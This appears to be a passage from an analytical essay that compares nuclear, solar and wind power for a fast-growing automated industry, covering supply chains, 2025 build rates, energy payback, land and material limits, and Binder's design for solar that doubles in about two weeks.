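Building a wind turbine is mostly ordinary heavy engineering. Workshops roll steel plate into tower sections and weld them, and foundries cast the hub and the frame that carries the machinery. On land, the tower stands on a reinforced-concrete base. Turbines use roughly 120 tonnes of steel per MW. Matching the output of a 1 GWe reactor would take a little over 3 GW of turbines, or about 630 machines of 5 MW each. They would contain ten times as much steel as the reactor plant.

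The blades are harder to make because they may be 60 to 100 metres long and must bend millions of times without cracking. Workers lay glass or carbon fibre in a mould, draw resin through it under vacuum and leave it to harden. Much of this is still done by hand. Finished blades are hard to transport, so a growing industry would probably make them near the wind farm.

A wind turbine's main bearings carry the weight of the rotor and the uneven push of the wind. Their steel rings can be more than two metres across, and manufacturers must harden them and grind them very accurately. A faulty bearing can shut down a turbine until a large crane arrives.

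Some wind turbines drive the generator directly and use strong permanent magnets, which contain the rare-earth metals neodymium and praseodymium and sometimes dysprosium. A direct-drive turbine needs around 600 kilograms of magnets per MW, so matching a reactor would take about 1,900 tonnes. China refines most of the world's rare earths. An industry without rare earths could build turbines with a gearbox and ordinary electromagnets, but these would have more moving parts to maintain.

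### Which chain is easiest to complete

Making solar and wind equipment involves many of the same steps as making products that an automated industry needs anyway. Solar cells and computer chips both start as polysilicon, which is made into crystals and then wafers. Robots need magnets and bearings, as wind turbines do, and electronics like those in inverters. Uranium enrichment and hafnium-free zirconium have almost no use outside nuclear power.

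The table gives a rough count, on the same basis as the earlier count of nuclear fuel processes, for an industry that already has general chemical, metal and machine works.

| Source | Processes shared with chip or robot factories | Other processes it would have to add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | Polysilicon, quartz crucibles, crystal growing, wafer sawing, doping, thin coatings, power electronics | Contact printing, solar glass, weatherproof sealing | 10 |
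| Wind | Glass fibre and resin, rare-earth refining, magnets, power electronics | Blade moulding, very large bearings, gearboxes or large generators | 7 |
| Nuclear (light-water) | Few or none | 14 fuel processes, heavy forgings, steam generators, coolant pumps, control rod drives | 18 |

An industry that made its own chips and robots would have to add only about three processes for solar or wind, but about 18 for nuclear. If it imported its chips and magnets, solar would lose much of this advantage. The count also does not include the scale of each process. A chip industry would already know how to make polysilicon, but solar panels use far more of it than chips do, so the industry would need much more capacity.

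A solar farm's panels need cleaning and slowly lose output, and its inverters need replacing every ten or fifteen years. If the industry lost its polysilicon plant, its existing panels would keep working for decades, but if it lost its enrichment plant, its light-water reactors would eventually run out of fuel.

### What the world built in 2025

The World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an annual survey critical of the industry, counted 4.4 GW of new nuclear capacity in 2025 (Ihédate, *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers*, 2026). According to *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*, an article by an anti-nuclear campaigner in The Ecologist, the report compared this with an estimated 793 GW of new solar and wind, 180 times as much. The 793 GW matches a November 2025 forecast for all renewables by the think tank Ember (2025). Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) gave a final count of 814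 GW, made up of 647 GW of solar and 167 GW of wind.

Other organisations count differently. IRENA (2026), the intergovernmental renewable energy agency, lists only 511 GW of new solar, probably in large part because Ember rates panels by their direct-current output, before the inverter. For nuclear, IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports three new reactors and 3 GW of new capacity.

Average output is a fairer comparison than capacity. Ember estimates that the new solar and wind can generate 1,046 terawatt-hours a year, according to TaiyangNews, an average of 119 GW. Balkan Green Energy News reports that wind turbines produce about 2.3 times as much as the same capacity of solar, so solar supplies about 75 GW of that average and wind 44 GW. At the 83.7 per cent capacity factor in the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), the 4.4 GW of new reactors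 would average 3.7 GW. The new solar and wind therefore have 180 times the capacity of the new reactors but 32 times their average output.

Much of that gap comes from policy, demand and cost. The Ecologist quotes a World Nuclear Association estimate that building 65 GW of reactors a year would roughly double the peak rate of the 1980s. That implies the world built about 32 GW in its best year, seven times as much as in 2025, with a much smaller economy. At today's capacity factor, those reactors would produce 27 GW on average, which narrows the gap to between four and five to one. Nuclear generation also doubled about every three years during the 1970s, as solar has over the past decade, though nuclear started from a lower base.

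Build rates in China are another way to separate politics from technology, because the government supports all three sources and builders finish reactors in about five years. In 2025 China added 378 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, which together would produce about 75 GW on average. The IEA says that 78 GW of reactors are under construction worldwide, half of them in China. If each takes a little over five years, China will add about 7 GW of nuclear capacity a year, or 6 GW of average output. Measured by average output, it is therefore adding solar and wind about twelve times as fast as nuclear. Policy still explains part of the difference, since China stopped approving reactors for a time after Fukushima.

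Cost explains much of the rest, but cost depends partly on the physical size of each unit. Panel prices fell by 90 per cent between 2015 and 2024, according to Ember. Philipps and Warmuth find in *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) that prices have dropped by about 27 per cent with each doubling of the total number produced. Manufacturers made roughly a billion panels for the solar capacity added in 2025, while builders finished three or four reactors. Because panels are so small, their makers get far more chances to improve them and can test a change within days. Solar would keep that advantage in an automated industry, even one without regulators or investors.

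### The three on the same tests

The table sets out the main measures. Figures without a named source are typical values or are worked out in this section.

| Test | Nuclear | Solar | Wind | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy payback (years) | 0.6 | 1 to 1.6 | 0.5 to 1 | Rombough and Koen, 1975; Philipps and Warmuth, 2026; Binder, 2026 |
| Construction time | 62 months in China; perhaps 2 to 3 years from order with robots | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 24 months | World Nuclear Association, 2026 (Chinese reactor) |
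| Usual unit | Over 1,000 MWe | 0.6 kW panel | 5 MW turbine | IEA, 2026 (nuclear) |
| Specialised processes | 18 | 10 | 7 | |
| Material most likely to run short | Uranium | Silver | Rare earths | |
| Land per GW of average output | 2 to 3 km², plus mines | 50 to 80 km² | 250 to 500 km² | |
| Capacity factor | 84% | 12% | 27% | World Nuclear Association, TaiyangNews and Balkan Green Energy News, 2026 |
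| Output in 2025 (TWh) | 2,812 | 2,778 | 2,715 | Ember, 2026 |
| Possible average output (GW) | 10,000 at peak on identified uranium | 190,000 to 300,000 on a tenth of all land | 15,000 on a tenth of all land | NEA and IAEA, 2026 (uranium) |

Nuclear has a slight advantage in energy payback. Philipps and Warmuth put the payback time of silicon panels at about one year, depending on location. Binder's input-output tables give 1.6 years for an all-electric economy that runs on present-day solar farms. If solar farms take six months to build, the earlier growth formula gives a shortest doubling time of 0.9 to 1.3 years. For large reactors, the shortest doubling time would be 1.6 years at the recent Chinese construction pace, and 0.9 to 1.2 years if robots built them in two to three years. These ranges overlap too much to show which source could grow faster.

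Solar is less sensitive to delay, however, because a solar farm can start supplying power one block at a time, while a reactor that is 95 per cent complete supplies none. A young industry could also add panels a few kilowatts at a time instead of waiting until it could use a whole gigawatt.

Storage adds to the cost of solar and wind. Supplying 1 GW through a 14-hour night takes about 15 GWh of batteries, allowing for losses. Stationary battery packs cost about $70 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to a survey by the research firm BloombergNEF, so the batteries would cost about $1.1 billion. The panels for the same supply in a desert would cost about $600 million at the 9 cents per watt quoted by Human Progress. Mounts, inverters and installation would add to both sums, and the batteries would not last through several cloudy days. Even so, the panels and batteries for 1 GW would together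 cost about $1.7 billion, while each of the later 300 MWe reactors at Darlington has a planned cost of C$4.4 billion.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* ranked solar with four hours of storage slightly behind nuclear, but prices have since moved in solar's favour. Ember reports that battery costs fell by 45 per cent in 2025. Builders installed about 250 GWh of batteries that year, enough to move 14 per cent of the new solar output to other hours.

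### Land, materials and the limits of growth

In a sunny region, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The best commercial panels convert just under a quarter of it to electricity, and dust, heat and wiring reduce that output by about a fifth, leaving 38 watts per square metre. Panels averaging 1 GW therefore cover 26 square kilometres. The whole farm covers two or three times that area because builders space the rows to keep panels from shading one another. Ember notes that the same panels produce about twice as much in Egypt as in Germany.

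Solar farms covering a tenth of the world's land, an area slightly smaller than Russia, could generate an average of 190,000 to 300,000 GW if all of that land were sunny. Reaching that level would take nine or ten doublings of today's solar output. Nuclear power now generates almost the same amount as solar, but identified uranium deposits would allow fewer than five doublings. Adding all the unconventional sources on land would bring the total to only about eight.

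Solar power would run short of silver long before it ran short of land. Solar panels use very roughly 10 tonnes of silver per GW, and known reserves are around 600,000 tonnes, enough for about 60,000 GW of panels. That allows four to five doublings, which is close to uranium's limit. But silver only carries current in a panel, and manufacturers have begun to replace it with copper, while reactors have no substitute for fissile material.

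Wind has less room to grow because turbines slow the air for those behind them. A single wind farm may average 2 to 4 watts per square metre of land, but farms that covered whole regions might average only about 1. At that density, a tenth of the world's land would provide 15,000 GW, which is between five and six doublings of today's wind output. Most of the ground between turbines would remain free for factories or solar panels.

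Solar power also warms the planet less than fission does. A reactor releases about 3 watts of heat for every watt of electricity it generates. Panels use sunlight that would reach the ground anyway, but they absorb more of it than the ground would. If desert sand reflects 35 per cent of the light and panels reflect 10 per cent, each square metre of panel absorbs an extra 50 watts, or about 1.3 watts for each watt of electricity. On dark soil, the extra heat would be about 0.3 watts per watt of electricity.

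### A solar design that could double in two weeks

Today's solar panels have heavy glass and frames so that they last for decades, but such a long life is of little use to an industry that doubles every few months. Binder therefore designed, on paper, a solar power system that would last one year and take as little energy as possible to build.

The panel is a plastic film that machines would unroll on the ground and fix with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, around a hundredth as much as a glass panel. The film contains a tandem cell, which has two light-absorbing layers. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures near-infrared. Both are made of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that each layer only needs to be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Thin coatings of aluminium oxide keep out moisture.

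At 25 per cent efficiency, the film would average 40 watts per square metre. Making it takes 4.1 megajoules per square metre, which it would generate in 1.2 days. A full system with storage and 1,000 km of transmission would take 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make it. Cables, converters and the power line account for nearly seven of those days, and the batteries for two. The panels account for just under two, because more of them are needed to make up for storage losses.

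The batteries would store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They need very little costly material, but they would return only about 55 per cent of the electricity put in, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for lithium-ion batteries. By Binder's figures, the whole system would weigh about 50,000 tonnes per GW of average output, mostly iron ore for the batteries and steel for the pylons. An older reactor plant contains more than 200,000 tonnes of steel and concrete per GWe.

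A payback time of 10.4 days would allow output to double every week if factories cost nothing. But in a fast-growing industry, each factory is so new that it has made few products over which to spread the energy used to build it. Binder adds a term that rises with the growth rate *g*:

*g* × (*T* + *Kg*) = 1.

Here *T* is the 10.4-day payback time without factories, and *K*, which measures the energy tied up in the factories, is 154 when time is in days. The solution is *g* = 0.054 a day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

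Nobody has built this system, and several parts of it are unproven. Researchers have made all-perovskite tandem cells with an efficiency of 28 per cent in the laboratory, but nobody manufactures them at scale. The battery depends on a catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would have to last a year. Binder used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, to estimate the size and build time of each of the 36 kinds of factory. Most of the estimated build times were two to three weeks, far faster than anyone builds such factories now.

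The result does not depend heavily on those build times. The same method would give a doubling time of about five weeks if every factory took six months to build, and about seven weeks if every factory took a year. Binder also ran the calculation with the amount of capital that today's factories use and got 32 days. Less efficient panels would also make little difference, because the panels are a small part of the total. A film that failed after three months would barely slow growth, since most of the film in use would be only a few weeks old.

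The catalyst is a greater concern because it lasts hundreds of hours, no longer than the industry takes to double once or twice. Binder says that simpler catalysts could replace it and would lower the battery's efficiency only to about 50 per cent.

The design uses caesium and iodine, and known reserves of both would run out before average output reached 100,000 GW, though the sea contains plenty of iodine. Once growth stopped, the industry would still have to replace the entire system every year, so it would need either near-perfect recycling or longer-lasting panels.

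The 16-day figure also applies only to the energy supply. Binder accepts that robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains and might limit growth more than energy does. An industry that took a year to double its robots would gain nothing from panels that doubled in two weeks, so it could use ordinary silicon panels.

Comparing this solar design with an existing reactor would be unfair to nuclear power, because nobody has costed an equally stripped-down reactor. Such a reactor might have a design life of a few years, thinner shielding and no provision for human access. Even if it generated the energy used to build it within one week, it could match solar's 16-day doubling time only if builders finished each plant in under seven weeks, including forging the vessel. Soldiers took eleven weeks just to assemble the PM-2A reactor from finished parts. A leaner design alone would therefore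 probably not close the gap.

### Where nuclear has the advantage

Fission is most attractive where power must be steady and land is scarce. A reactor site of two or three square kilometres can supply as much power as a solar farm at least twenty times its size. The smaller site could matter on a small island or in a crowded industrial region, though an industry without people could presumably build in deserts.

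Reactors also produce heat directly. A factory that needed only steam could use nearly all of the 3 GW of heat from a 1 GWe plant. A solar farm would need to generate 3 GW of electricity to supply the same heat through electric heaters. Water-cooled reactors can supply steam at up to about 300°C, which suits distillation, desalination, alumina refining and the production of heavy water. Helium-cooled reactors such as HTR-PM reach about 750°C, hot enough for many chemical processes. Neither is hot enough to make cement or melt steel. The factories would have to be close to the reactor because pipes lose heat over long distances.

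Nuclear power's clearest advantage is in places with little sun. In the high Arctic, the sun stays below the horizon for months. Batteries that could supply 1 GW for 90 days would have to store about 2,200 GWh, which would cost around $150 billion at the 2025 price. On most of the Moon, night lasts two weeks. Sunlight at Jupiter is only a twenty-seventh as strong as at Earth. A reactor can run without sunlight, though in space it would need large radiators to get rid of its waste heat.

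On Earth, power lines weaken this argument. In Binder's design, lengthening the line from 1,000 to 3,000 km raises the payback time from 10 days to 28, still far shorter than all but the very lowest estimates for existing reactor designs. A dark or cloudy site within a few thousand kilometres of a desert could therefore run on solar power. Fission would have the stronger case where a line could not reach, or where the industry could not protect one.
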